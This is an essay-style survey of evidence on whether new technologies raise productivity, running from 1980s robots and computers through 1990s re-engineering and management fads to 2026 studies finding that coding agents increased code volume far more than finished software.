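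GM's behaviour in 1985 showed very little about what the company would gain from robots, though it gave observers excellent grounds for optimism. GM was rich and well informed, was spending $10 billion a year, and had reorganised itself from top to bottom. Its efforts were sincere, and the technology did eventually work. According to the Tuck School of Business case, people at the time asked "how many robots do you have?", much as some companies now count the tokens their engineers use.

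## Business computers, 1970s to 2010s

American companies spent billions of dollars on computers in the 1970s and 1980s, yet their productivity grew more slowly than in the decades before. In July 1987 Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. The table shows average yearly productivity growth in private US business outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*.

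| Period | Labour productivity | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 1960–73 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 1973–81 | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 1981–97 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 2005–18 | 1.4% | 0.4% |

Economists usually date the productivity slowdown from 1973 to 1995. Stiroh (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, reported that labour productivity grew 1.35% a year in that period, compared with 2.87% a year between 1947 and 1973. Over 22 years, output per hour rises 34% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one.

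The surge that followed lasted about a decade. Annual labor productivity growth rose from 1.1% in 1995 to a peak of 4.3% in 2002, then fell back to 1.1% by 2006 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor productivity growth*). These are revised figures; the Bureau first reported 4.4% for 2003 and 4.1% for 2004, then cut them to 3.8% and 2.9%. Gordon and Sayed (2024) found that productivity growth between 2010 and 2019, at 1.1% a year, was the slowest of any decade in recorded US history.

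### Explanations for the paradox

One explanation was that computers did raise output but statisticians failed to count it. Economists have long thought that official figures measure services badly, as *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* notes in Issues in Science and Technology. Online banking, for example, saves customers a trip to the branch, but no one records the saving as output. The McKinsey Global Institute's *US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001), which had an advisory committee chaired by Solow, checked this explanation in two industries. It judged that the extra convenience of hotels' central booking systems was probably modest, and that counting the convenience of online banking would not have reversed the slowdown in retail banks' productivity growth. The statistics could also overstate productivity. Stephen Roach, an economist who doubted the later surge, argued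 that computers let office staff work longer days and that the statistics missed the extra hours.

A simpler explanation was that companies did not yet own enough computers to matter. Growth accounting, which Solow pioneered to separate equipment's contribution to growth from TFP, supports this. Oliner and Sichel (2000) calculated in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* that the stock of computer hardware grew about 17% a year in the early 1990s but earned only 1.4% of business income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to growth (0.17 × 1.4%).

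The income share can't be observed directly, so Oliner and Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated it from what a computer must earn to be worth buying. In 1997 a personal computer had to earn 68% of its value every year: 4% as an ordinary return, 30% to cover depreciation and 34% to cover the falling price of computers. Even at that rate, computers' total earnings were small because computers were a small part of companies' capital. Oliner and Sichel had reached the same conclusion in 1994, when they attributed the supposed puzzle to unrealistic expectations.

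Their explanation of why computers contributed so little to growth before 1995 has held up well. As the stock of computers grew rapidly in the late 1990s, its estimated contribution to growth more than doubled. But a small stock of computers cannot explain why growth slowed in the 1970s, and Oliner and Sichel did not try to explain that.

The economists Martin Baily and Robert Gordon suggested that many companies used computers to take business from each other. Suppose two insurers each have 1,000 customers. One buys a computer system to target the other's customers and wins 100 of them, so the other buys the same system and wins them back. Each purchase made sense for the company that made it, but together the two insurers now serve the same 2,000 customers at a higher cost. If this was common, studies of individual firms would find that computers were profitable while the national figures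 showed no gain in productivity.

The remaining explanation was that, as with electric motors, companies needed years to reorganise around computers before they gained much. Michael Kiley, also at the Federal Reserve, built a strong version of this explanation into the growth-accounting framework. He assumed that installing computers disrupts a company's normal work, and estimated that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s. Oliner and Sichel objected that, in Kiley's model, the costs of training and support would mostly disappear once the investment boom ended, whereas even mature systems need constant upkeep. Stiroh added that productivity revived in the late 1990s just as spending on computers accelerated, when by Kiley's reasoning the disruption should have been at its worst. The better evidence for a delay comes from individual companies.

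### Computers and reorganised work

Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that spending on information systems made a substantial and statistically significant contribution to the output of large companies. Previous studies, all of which used older data, had not found such a contribution. Their paper, *Is Information Systems Spending Productive?*, combined five yearly surveys of several hundred firms, for a total of 1,121 observations. Together, the firms produced about $1.8 trillion of output in 1991.

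Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, then tested whether the contribution grew with time. They followed 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994 and compared changes in each firm's computers with changes in its output and productivity. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as one always having been better run than another. Over one year, the gain was about what an ordinary investment of the same cost would bring. Over five to seven years, it was up to five times as large. The size of the long-run effect is uncertain. AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of an earlier article by the pair, puts it at two to eight times the short-run effect.

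Brynjolfsson and Hitt think that firms spent the intervening years changing how they worked. If so, computers did not earn five times the normal return, because the calculation includes the benefits of the reorganisation but leaves out most of its cost. Another possible explanation is that companies growing for other reasons could afford more computers, so growth and computer purchases would go together over several years.

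An office example shows why reorganising should matter so much. An early version of *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, by Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, describes a department that collects payment from customers. A computer that replaces the clerks saves some wages and also records which customers pay late. If the company changes its rules so that salespeople see that record during a sale, they can refuse credit to bad payers. That gain requires the computer, the new rule and staff who can use their judgement, and none of them achieves much alone. Barcode scanners similarly saved supermarket cashiers some time, but were worth far more once managers used the sales data to manage stock, prices and promotions.

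Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) tested whether computers, reorganised work and new products reinforce one another. If they do, the same firms should tend to adopt all three, and the combination should raise productivity by more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers found evidence of both in detailed data on US firms. The reorganised firms gave staff broader jobs and more say in decisions, often in self-managing teams, and employed more skilled people. According to AcaWiki, firms that combined computers with decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither, and firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off.

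This is the best statistical evidence from the computer age that firms gain from reorganising. But managers chose whether to reorganise, so some of the 5% may come from better managers, who would have done well anyway. The 5% is also much smaller than the doublings that executives now report, although it measures the output of whole firms, while the doublings are mostly for tasks.

### The surge of 1995 to 2004

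Studies of individual firms cannot show whether those firms gained at their rivals' expense, but economists could use data from the late 1990s to study whole industries. Oliner and Sichel found that labour productivity growth rose from about 1.6% a year in the first half of the 1990s to nearly 2.7% in the second half. They attributed almost half a percentage point of the increase to companies using more computers, software and communications equipment, and another quarter of a point to rapid progress in making computers and the chips inside them. Together, these two factors accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

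The half point for using computers depends on an assumption very close to the argument from behaviour. Growth accountants assume that companies buy equipment only when it earns a normal return, so they credit every purchase with that return. Stiroh noted that if companies bought computers and never switched them on, this method would still show a contribution from the computers and correspondingly lower growth in total factor productivity.

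Stiroh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested whether information technology raised productivity instead of assuming that it did. He compared productivity growth in 61 industries in 1987–95 and 1995–99. Growth rose in nearly two thirds of them, and by about one percentage point more in the industries that used information technology most than in the others. Industries that had invested heavily in the technology in the early 1990s had faster productivity growth in the late 1990s, which suggests that the investment preceded the gains. The 26 technology-using industries contributed 0.66 percentage points to the national acceleration in productivity, the two that made the technology contributed 0.16, and the other 33 contributed 0.08.

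These results count against the redistribution theory. If insurers merely take customers from one another, their gains and losses cancel out, and the industry as a whole shows no improvement.

The McKinsey Global Institute found a much narrower surge. It attributed nearly all the acceleration to six sectors: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. In the other 53 sectors, labour productivity grew by only 0.3% a year. Those sectors had accounted for 62% of the economy's increase in the use of information technology, yet their total factor productivity fell by 0.3% a year, after rising by 0.4% a year before. The two studies' findings are closer than they seem, because a few large industries can account for most of what a group of 26 contributes. Stiroh gives more weight to how many industries improved, and the McKinsey team to how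 much each one added to the national total.

In retail, the improvement began with Wal-Mart. In 1987 it had 9% of the general-merchandise market and was 40% more productive than its competitors. By the mid-1990s it had 27% and was 48% more productive. Its rivals copied its very large stores, warehouse methods, electronic ordering and wireless barcode scanners, and raised their own productivity by 28% between 1995 and 1999. So a change that spreads by imitation can still be worthwhile. Wal-Mart's competitors could see its productivity lead in its prices and growing market share, and they were losing customers to it. A company has much weaker grounds for copying a rival's team structure if it has not seen the rival's results.

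Even in the six sectors, some of the gains had little to do with how companies worked. Almost half of the improvement in general-merchandise retailing came from shoppers choosing more expensive goods, and half of that in securities trading came from the stock-market boom.

Other industries spent heavily and gained little. Retail banks bought an average of two personal computers per employee between 1995 and 1999 and collected large amounts of customer data that they had yet to use productively. Their productivity growth slowed. Across the economy, companies spent much of the money on replacing old systems that they feared would fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000, or on upgrading computers to stay compatible with everyone else, rather than on raising productivity immediately. Heavy spending on computers in 1999 was therefore an unreliable sign of rising productivity, since it was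 accurate for wholesalers but not for banks.

Gordon, still the best-known sceptic, attributed half a percentage point of the acceleration to the economic boom, during which companies get more out of the same staff. He thought that computers had earned almost no return outside durable goods manufacturing. Stiroh replied that a boom should have lifted most industries, whereas the heaviest users of technology gained the most. Later growth also weakened Gordon's argument. Productivity grew by 2.7% in 2001, even though a recession began that year, and by 4.3% in 2002.

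However, companies' spending on technology collapsed after 2000, so the continued growth was also a problem for economists who attributed the surge to how much companies were buying. The growth fits the theory of delay better, since firms could still have been learning to use the computers they had bought in the 1990s.

Murray (2017), in *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, found that US business productivity grew 1.9 percentage points a year more slowly between 2004 and 2015 than between 1995 and 2004. The cause was probably not specific to the US, because Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, reported slowdowns in 27 of 32 rich countries. The gains from reorganising around computers may have been large but come only once. For example, a retailer cannot rebuild its warehouses around barcode scanners every year.

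### Doubts about computer-using factories

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, questioned whether computers had done even this much in manufacturing. They compared 387 American manufacturing industries to see whether output per worker grew faster between 1980 and 2009 in those that devoted more of their investment to computers. At first sight, output per worker rose by about 10% more per decade for each standard deviation of extra computer investment (roughly the typical gap between an industry and the average).

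Nearly all of this came from the industries that made computers. Among the other 359 industries, those that used computers heavily gained a few percentage points on the rest in the late 1990s but had lost that whole advantage by 2009. The researchers then tried another measure, the use of 17 advanced technologies such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, in 120 industries. Heavy users of these technologies improved faster than the others in the 1980s and 1990s, but not after 1999.

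The most troubling result from Acemoglu and colleagues is that output per worker rose in the industries that invested most in technology because employment fell even faster than output. Both fell relative to other industries during the 1990s. If an industry's output falls by 10% and its workforce by 15%, output per worker rises by about 6%, even though the industry produces less. A technology that cuts costs should normally let an industry lower its prices and sell more. Acemoglu and colleagues found that neither unmeasured improvements in quality nor customers who buy little more when prices fall could fully explain the decline in output.

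The study covered only manufacturing, so it left out retail and wholesale, which supplied much of the productivity surge. Because it compared industries, it also missed any gain that heavy and light users of computers shared. Still, its result is a reason to be cautious about judging companies by output or revenue per employee after layoffs, because those figures can rise even as a company shrinks.

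### The productivity J-curve

In a chapter on AI, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that the Solow paradox had returned, and that optimism about a technology and poor productivity figures can both be justified. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) turned the theory of delay into a model, which starts from the fact that reorganising takes work. Staff who redesign a process, train colleagues or move records to a new system are producing something valuable, but statisticians mostly do not count it as output because the company does not sell it.

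Suppose a company's staff and equipment can produce 100 units a year. One year, the company diverts 2 units' worth of effort to redesigning its work. The next year, everyone returns to normal duties and the new process yields 3 extra units.

| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | 100 | 98 | 103 |
| Effort spent on the redesign | 0 | 2 | 0 |
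| Total | 100 | 100 | 103 |

Measured output falls by 2% and then rises by about 5% (103/98), although the company never becomes less productive and its capacity rises by only 3%. Measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. Actual total factor productivity would rise by less than 3%, because the redesign is itself a kind of capital and part of the extra output is the return on it.

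The distortion comes from changes in the amount of hidden investment. If the company spent 2 units on redesign every year, the statistics would leave out the same 2 units each time, and measured growth would be almost right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the yearly understatement of TFP growth for a given kind of equipment is

The formula multiplies hidden investment per dollar of counted investment by counted investment as a share of output, and then by the growth of counted investment minus the growth of the capital stock.

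For example, suppose that every dollar spent on software brings nine dollars of uncounted reorganisation, that software spending equals 2% of output, and that it grows by 10% a year while the capital stock grows by 5%. Official TFP growth is then too low by 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.9 percentage points a year. If growth in software spending slows to 2%, official TFP growth is too high by about 0.5 points.

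Applying this to real data requires an estimate of investment that nobody records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from share prices, reasoning that investors pay for a company's hidden assets as well as its visible ones. An earlier study had found that each dollar of computer capital went with about $12 of market value, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed $10 for both software and hardware. But the margin of error on the $12 estimate runs from about $4 to $20. The method also assumes that investors value companies correctly. When they are too excited about a technology, the method counts the extra market value as hidden investment.

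A later version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), the published paper, kept the second figure. If these estimates are anywhere near right, American companies built trillions of dollars' worth of uncounted assets. But this does little to explain the two disappointing periods. In the 2018 draft, the gap between official and corrected figures became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark. The draft's correction also made the later slowdown larger. Official annual TFP growth fell by 1.23 percentage points after 2004, while corrected growth fell by 1.68 points, because companies had been making even more hidden investment during the surge.

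### Testing the J-curve

One objection to the J-curve is that it can excuse any disappointing figure. When productivity is low, a supporter can say that companies are investing, and when it rises, the supporter can say that the investment has paid off. An executive can use the same argument to defend a reorganisation that has failed.

In the J-curve model, hidden investment distorts measured growth only while spending is growing at a different rate from the capital stock. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no distortion from research and development, where spending had been steady for decades. For computer hardware, where investment had slowed, they estimated that official figures overstated growth by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016. So a J-curve cannot explain weak productivity in a company or country whose spending on a technology has levelled off.

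Another check is whether the hidden investment could be large enough to explain the shortfall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that for AI to explain the whole shortfall in US growth in 2017, companies would have had to make $107 billion of hidden investment in it. Their measured spending on AI the year before was $26 billion to $39 billion, so the hidden investment would have been $2.70 to $4.10 for each measured dollar. The researchers thought this plausible but did not conclude that it had happened, and they later described AI's effect on the figures as small but growing. The check is easier within a single company, where managers can count the hours staff spend on training and redesign and see whether these come close to accounting for the missing output.

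Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest using data on individual firms to test whether a new technology brings significant hidden investment. If it does not, they would not class it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Their measure of hidden investment weakens this test, because a stock-market bubble in AI companies would make almost any AI spending pass.

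The J-curve explanation would be easier to test with a deadline for the gains. Firms that bought computers had their largest gains within five to seven years, so the firms that reorganised around AI agents first should show higher output per hour well before those that reorganised last. If they do not, the J-curve is a poor explanation for the missing gains, as it was for General Motors. It also gives little support to a company that announces a reorganisation and a large gain in finished output at the same time, because in the model the costs come first and the gains later.

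## Re-engineering, downsizing and management fashions in the 1990s

By 1990 many American companies had spent heavily on computers and seen little benefit. In *Reengineering Work* (1990), Michael Hammer, a consultant and former computer science professor at MIT, argued that this was because companies were using computers to speed up old procedures. He said they should scrap those procedures and design new ones around what computers could do, which he called re-engineering. Within a few years most large American companies said they were doing it, and by the late 1990s many people associated the word mainly with layoffs.

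### What Hammer proposed

Hammer traced the trouble to the way companies divided work. Since the Industrial Revolution they had broken each process into narrow tasks, put the people who did each task in their own department, and hired managers to coordinate them. Files waited every time they moved between departments. One insurer estimated that a policy application spent 22 days in the company, but staff worked on it for only 17 minutes. A computer that did those 17 minutes of work instantly would barely have shortened the customer's wait. Companies could save much more time by removing the handovers, usually by giving the whole job to one person or a small team, with software supplying the knowledge that specialists used to hold.

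Ford's accounts payable department is the best-known example. In the early 1980s it employed more than 500 people in North America, and managers hoped new computer systems would cut that by about 20%. Then they learned that Mazda did the same job with five people. Even after allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford reckoned its department was five times too big.

Ford's clerks spent most of their time on mismatches. They had to match 14 items across the buyers' purchase order, the loading dock's receipt and the supplier's invoice, and they investigated whenever something disagreed. Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. Buyers entered each order in a shared database, and the clerk on the dock checked the delivery against the order and either accepted the goods or sent them back. The computer then matched three items and prepared the cheque. Where Ford introduced this system, it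 needed 75% fewer people.

If that cut had covered all 500 clerks, 125 people would have done the work of 500, quadrupling output per clerk. The original plan would have left 400 clerks, a gain of 25%. The gain across the whole purchasing process was smaller, because buyers and dock clerks took over some of the checking, and Hammer gives no figure for their time. He also made his living advising companies on such changes. A large saving is still easy to believe, since most of the old department's work was sorting out disagreements that the new process prevented.

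Hammer's examples can't show how often re-engineering worked. According to strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*, he and his colleagues at the Index Group, a consulting firm, had collected stories of companies that redesigned their work, and he coined the term "re-engineering" in 1987. Ford had begun its overhaul years earlier. The collection was unlikely to include companies that had tried something similar and gained nothing.

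In 1993 Hammer and James Champy, a co-founder of Index, published the bestseller *Reengineering the Corporation*. It defined re-engineering as "the fundamental rethinking and radical redesign of business processes" to achieve dramatic improvements in cost, quality, service and speed. *Business Process Reengineering*, a history of the movement, cites a survey by Champy's firm, which sold re-engineering, that found 69% of US companies had a re-engineering initiative in 1994. In a 1996 survey by the pollster Louis Harris, 60% of companies had undertaken a formal project in the previous two years, mainly to cut costs.

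### The 70% failure rate

Many writers on management say that 70% of re-engineering projects failed. The figure comes from one passage in Hammer and Champy's book, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Debunked*, which gives an "unscientific estimate" that as many as 50 to 70% of the organisations that tried re-engineering "do not achieve the dramatic results they intended". Some of those organisations may still have gained a good deal. If 70% did fail, a company's decision to re-engineer was poor evidence that it would gain anything.

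Lean Blog's *Do 90% of Lean Transformations Really Fail?* (2026), by the consultant Mark Graban, traces how the failure rate was cited afterwards. Within a year or two, academic papers were citing the upper end of the range as an established finding. Bain & Company's *The User's Guide to Reengineering* told executives that 70% of all re-engineering efforts fail, credited this to Hammer, and then described the "truly spectacular" results that Bain had seen. strategy+business went further, writing that studies had established that 70% or more of the projects "actually made things worse". In a 1995 book with Steven Stanton, Hammer objected that re-engineering had "no inherent success or failure rate". Hughes, in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, reviewed five published claims of a 70% failure rate for organisational change in general and found no valid and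 reliable evidence for it.

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as failure. Graban cites a review by Carlos Cândido and Sergio Santos of published failure estimates for total quality management, a company-wide effort to prevent defects that was also popular at the time. They counted a programme as a failure if the company planned it but never carried it out, or carried it out with poor results. The average failure rate was 37.7%. Graban also criticises a 2020 report in which the consulting firm BCG claimed that 70% of digital transformations fall short of their objectives. In BCG's breakdown, 30% of companies met their targets, 44% created some value but less than they had planned, and 26% created little value. The failure rate was therefore 70% if success meant meeting the targets, but 26% if it meant creating any real benefit. These scores came mostly from 825 senior executives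 judging their own projects, probably generously.

The same ambiguity affects coding agents. A company that promised to triple its output and raised it by 15% would have failed by Hammer and Champy's standard, but an economist would consider the increase a remarkable success.

### Layoffs in the name of re-engineering

Thomas Davenport had almost as good a claim as Hammer to have invented re-engineering. He had worked with Hammer at Index, and *The New Industrial Engineering* (Davenport and Short, 1990) proposed redesigning business processes around information technology in the same summer as Hammer's article. In 1995 he criticised the movement in *The Fad That Forgot People*, the cover story of the first issue of *Fast Company*. Hammer and Champy also apologised in public, and all three said, more or less, that in their enthusiasm they had forgotten about the people who did the work.

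Davenport had become alarmed around 1994, when the telephone company Pacific Bell, which he was advising, announced that it would lay off 10,000 people through re-engineering. He knew that its new process designs were far too incomplete for anyone to work out how many people they would need. In *Why It's Hard to Redesign Work Processes with AI* (May 2026), Davenport recalled several companies that said they were re-engineering "but were really just laying off people". He thinks companies are now doing the same with AI, because blaming AI for layoffs is much easier than redesigning work.

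This testimony deserves weight because Davenport was criticising an idea that had made his name, but he says only that such companies existed, not how common they were. Lean Enterprise Institute's *The Reengineering Is Coming* reports that large US firms announced about 600,000 layoffs in 1993, a quarter more than the year before, and that 18 of the 25 biggest downsizings (72%) were at companies pursuing re-engineering. According to the same article, 69% of Fortune 500 companies had a re-engineering initiative in 1994, so re-engineering was about as common among the biggest job-cutters as among large companies generally. Nearly every large company now has an AI programme, so it is just as uninformative to learn that a company cutting jobs has one.

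Re-engineering also lent itself to layoffs. Art Kleiner argued in strategy+business that executives wanted results and that staff reductions were the easiest ones to measure. Hammer made matters worse by insisting that re-engineering was "an all-or-nothing proposition". Kleiner pointed out that about half the work of writing software is finding and removing errors, as Hammer, a computer scientist, knew well. Companies that redesigned everything at once left no time to find and remove errors in the new process, and many managers felt pressure to pretend there were none.

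### Productivity in plants that cut jobs

The conventional wisdom in the early 1990s was that American manufacturers had become more productive by shedding workers. National totals seemed to confirm this, because manufacturing employment had fallen during the 1980s while productivity rose. Martin Baily, Eric Bartelsman and John Haltiwanger tested the belief in *Downsizing and Productivity Growth* (1994), using government records of individual plants to separate those that had cut jobs from those that had added them. Plants that raised both productivity and employment contributed almost as much to the sector's productivity growth as plants that raised productivity while cutting jobs.

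An invented example with three plants shows how the totals could mislead.

| | Workers before | Workers after | Output before | Output after | Change in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 100 | 70 | 100 | 84 | +20% |
| Plant B | 100 | 110 | 100 | 132 | +20% |
| Plant C | 100 | 80 | 100 | 76 | −5% |
| Total | 300 | 260 | 300 | 292 | +12% |

Plant B did as well as plant A while hiring, and plant C cut a fifth of its workers and got worse. A reader who saw only the bottom row would miss this and conclude that job cuts had raised productivity.

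Baily and his colleagues found striking differences between industries, regions and sizes of plant, but most of the variation in how plants fared came from factors particular to each plant. In a follow-up, *Labor Productivity*, Baily, Bartelsman and Haltiwanger asked why output per worker tends to fall in recessions and recover in booms. Their results favoured the explanation that plants become less productive when they downsize, presumably because the remaining workers have to reorganise to cover for those who left.

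These studies covered factories, and the first covered the years before Hammer's article, so they are only indirect evidence about re-engineered offices or software teams. They don't show that cutting jobs is useless, since plants that cut jobs and became more productive accounted for a large part of the growth. But they weaken the case for treating layoffs as a sign of rising productivity. Companies where coding agents work well might hire more engineers, and those companies would be missing from a list of companies that have announced cuts.

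### What companies gain from following a fashion

Techniques such as re-engineering spread fast despite uncertain results, and Eric Abrahamson's *Management Fashion* (1996) offers an explanation. It describes a management fashion as a passing belief, shared by many managers, that some technique represents the latest progress. Consulting firms, management gurus, business magazines and business schools create these fashions. They compete to be the first to sense what managers are beginning to want, then present a technique that meets the demand as the latest advance and sell it to them. This can happen without dishonesty, and it can go on for years without anyone checking the results. Abrahamson noted that Henry Mintzberg, another management scholar, had compared companies' swings between centralised and decentralised structures to the rise and fall of women's hemlines.

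In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) studied 100 of the largest US industrial companies to test what companies get out of following management fashions. They counted the newspaper and magazine articles linking each company to quality programmes, self-managing teams or "empowerment" (giving workers more say). Because publicity is a poor guide to what companies do, they also used data from two other researchers, one of whom had interviewed companies' quality managers in depth. By that measure, 36 of the companies had made a serious effort to adopt total quality management.

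The study measured financial performance by combining returns on sales, assets and equity. Companies associated with the fashionable techniques did not improve more than others over three, four or five years. Over one year, those whose press coverage focused most on the techniques did slightly worse.

Their reputations still improved. *Fortune* magazine asked about 11,000 executives, directors and financial analysts each year to rate large companies. Between 1991 and 1995, companies with serious quality programmes gained about 0.35 points relative to others with similar profits, size and earlier ratings, a sizeable difference given that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Press coverage of the techniques raised a company's rating beyond any effect from adopting them. Financial analysts, who are paid to forecast profits, were as impressed as rival executives. The techniques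 improved opinions of qualities that are hard to check, such as innovativeness and good management, but did not significantly affect ratings of financial soundness or the use of assets.

Chief executives whose companies the press linked to the techniques received higher salaries and bonuses, even after Staw and Epstein allowed for company size, profits and the make-up of the board. Their long-term pay, which companies usually tie to performance targets, did not rise. Staw and Epstein could not tell whether executives adopted the techniques to raise their pay or were simply lucky. Either way, boards rewarded fashionable reorganisations before anyone could see a financial return from them.

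The finding on financial performance is less certain than the one on reputation. Staw and Epstein estimated that quality programmes had a slightly positive effect on later performance, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.5 on an index with a standard deviation of about 0.9. So the programmes could have improved performance about as much as reputation, and a sample of 100 companies might have been too small to detect it. They also measured profits, which exclude any gain that companies pass on to customers. They acknowledged that data on individual plants, or on defects, might have been more favourable.

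Their study left out re-engineering, but a similar one covered it. *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research on 109 large companies and eight innovations in business computing, including re-engineering. The more often articles mentioned a company alongside an innovation that was growing in popularity, the higher the company's reputation the following year.

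### Dot-com names

During the internet boom, companies could raise their share prices without reorganising. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that switched to internet-style "dotcom" names. Their shares returned about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. The rise was similar whether or not the company had much to do with the internet.

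Cooper and colleagues saw no sign that the gain faded and described it as permanent. That claim was hard to defend after the crash of mid-2000. In a later study that Rau describes on his website, companies hurried to remove "dot.com" from their names, and investors rewarded them for that too. The University of Utah's Eccles School of Business, where Cooper teaches, says companies have since added words such as "crypto" to their names to keep up with newer fads.

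Changing a company's name is an extreme case, because it costs almost nothing and doesn't change the work. Investors had a better reason to buy Block's shares when it cut 40% of its staff, since the company will pay less in wages. But they would have had that reason even if AI had contributed nothing.

### Practices that outlast the fashion

Management fashions can spread useful practices, some of which outlast the fashion. Staw and Epstein cite Robert Cole, who argued that the quality movement, despite its overblown claims, had clearly helped American companies make better products and narrow the gap with Japan. The fashion for Japanese methods drew on real successes such as Toyota's at Fremont.

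The best evidence that such practices raise productivity comes from a randomised experiment. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). The consultants helped managers introduce the kind of routines that the quality movement had long recommended, such as recording defects and machine breakdowns, controlling stocks of materials and holding daily meetings about quality. The comparison plants received only a diagnosis of their problems and typically did not adopt the more complex practices.

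Productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the plants that received consulting. The Innovation Growth Lab reports that defects fell by about a third and stocks by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4%. Annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself in roughly nine months. Within three years, the firms that received the help had also opened more plants. Because the researchers chose at random which plants received it, already having better managers can't explain the difference.

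The experiment tested specific routines in one industry, with consultants helping to put them into practice. It lends little support to redesigning a whole company at once, or to cutting staff before designing the new process. It does show that changing management practices can produce measurable gains within a year, so companies that reorganise around agents may not always need longer than that to show results.

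The researchers concluded that lack of information was the main reason the Indian firms had not already adopted these routines. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* explains that owners had often never heard of the less common practices, such as daily factory meetings. They knew about simple ones, such as recording defects, but apparently doubted that these would raise profits. Competition had not driven the badly run firms out of business.

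The argument from behaviour depends on managers knowing what makes their companies productive. The owners of these firms had strong financial reasons to find out and could have seen the defects on their own factory floors, yet they passed up a profitable change for years. Managers can be just as wrong about the practices they adopt.

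## Coding agents across 718 firms and 100,000 developers

The owners of the Indian textile mills misjudged what would make their plants productive. Software companies should find this easier to judge, because developers leave a dated electronic record of nearly every step of their work. In 2026, two teams of economists used such records to follow firms and developers before and after they adopted coding agents. Both found that agents substantially increased the amount of code but increased the amount of finished software much less.

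### From code to users

Suppose a developer wants to add a currency converter to an online shop. She writes lines of code, usually in several files, and saves each coherent piece of work as a commit, with a short description. When the converter seems to work, she submits her commits as a pull request. Once a colleague approves it, the team can include the converter in the next release, though many customers will never use it.

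Each step takes additional work. If an agent writes the converter in an hour instead of a week, someone still has to check that it rounds correctly, decide when to release it and persuade customers to try it. The measured effect of an agent therefore depends heavily on which step a researcher studies. The 79% rise in pull requests that Salesforce reported is from the middle of the process, before any customer has received anything.

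### Completed work at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events, such as commits and calendar meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton compared the change in an adopter's output with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences. To take invented numbers, if an adopter's pull requests rise by 30% while those of the comparison firms rise by 7%, the estimated effect of AI is 23 percentage points.

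This comparison works only if the adopters would have followed the same path as the other firms without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because buying such tools involves security checks, legal approval and pilots, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. But a firm might hurry the approvals because it is about to expand, which would make AI look better than it is, or because it is in trouble and wants to save money, which would make AI look worse.

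Older AI assistants, which suggest code as a developer types or answer questions in a chat window, had small effects. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These averages include everyone at an adopting firm, even people who hardly use the tools, which is probably why they are lower than in many other studies.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks that teams closed in Jira, a program for tracking work, where a team closes a task once its code is running in the live product. They also counted completed "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could not be distinguished from zero, and the estimates rule out a gain above 12%. If the true gain in pull requests was 23%, between none and about half of it reached finished work.

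If agents allowed teams to take on bigger tasks, a simple count would miss some of the gain. To check this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

The study could have missed a 10% rise in finished software, which would be twice the advantage that firms in the 1990s had from combining computers with decentralised work. But its result rules out the doublings that executives describe, at least at the average firm that adopted agents before the spring of 2026.

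Code review was the obstacle. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more code to read, and each piece needed more of their attention. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the code for revision.

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment either. They counted total staff from LinkedIn profiles and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers was much less precise, and they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a typical adopter could have lost a tenth of its engineers without the study detecting it. The data also end before the cuts that Coinbase announced in May 2026.

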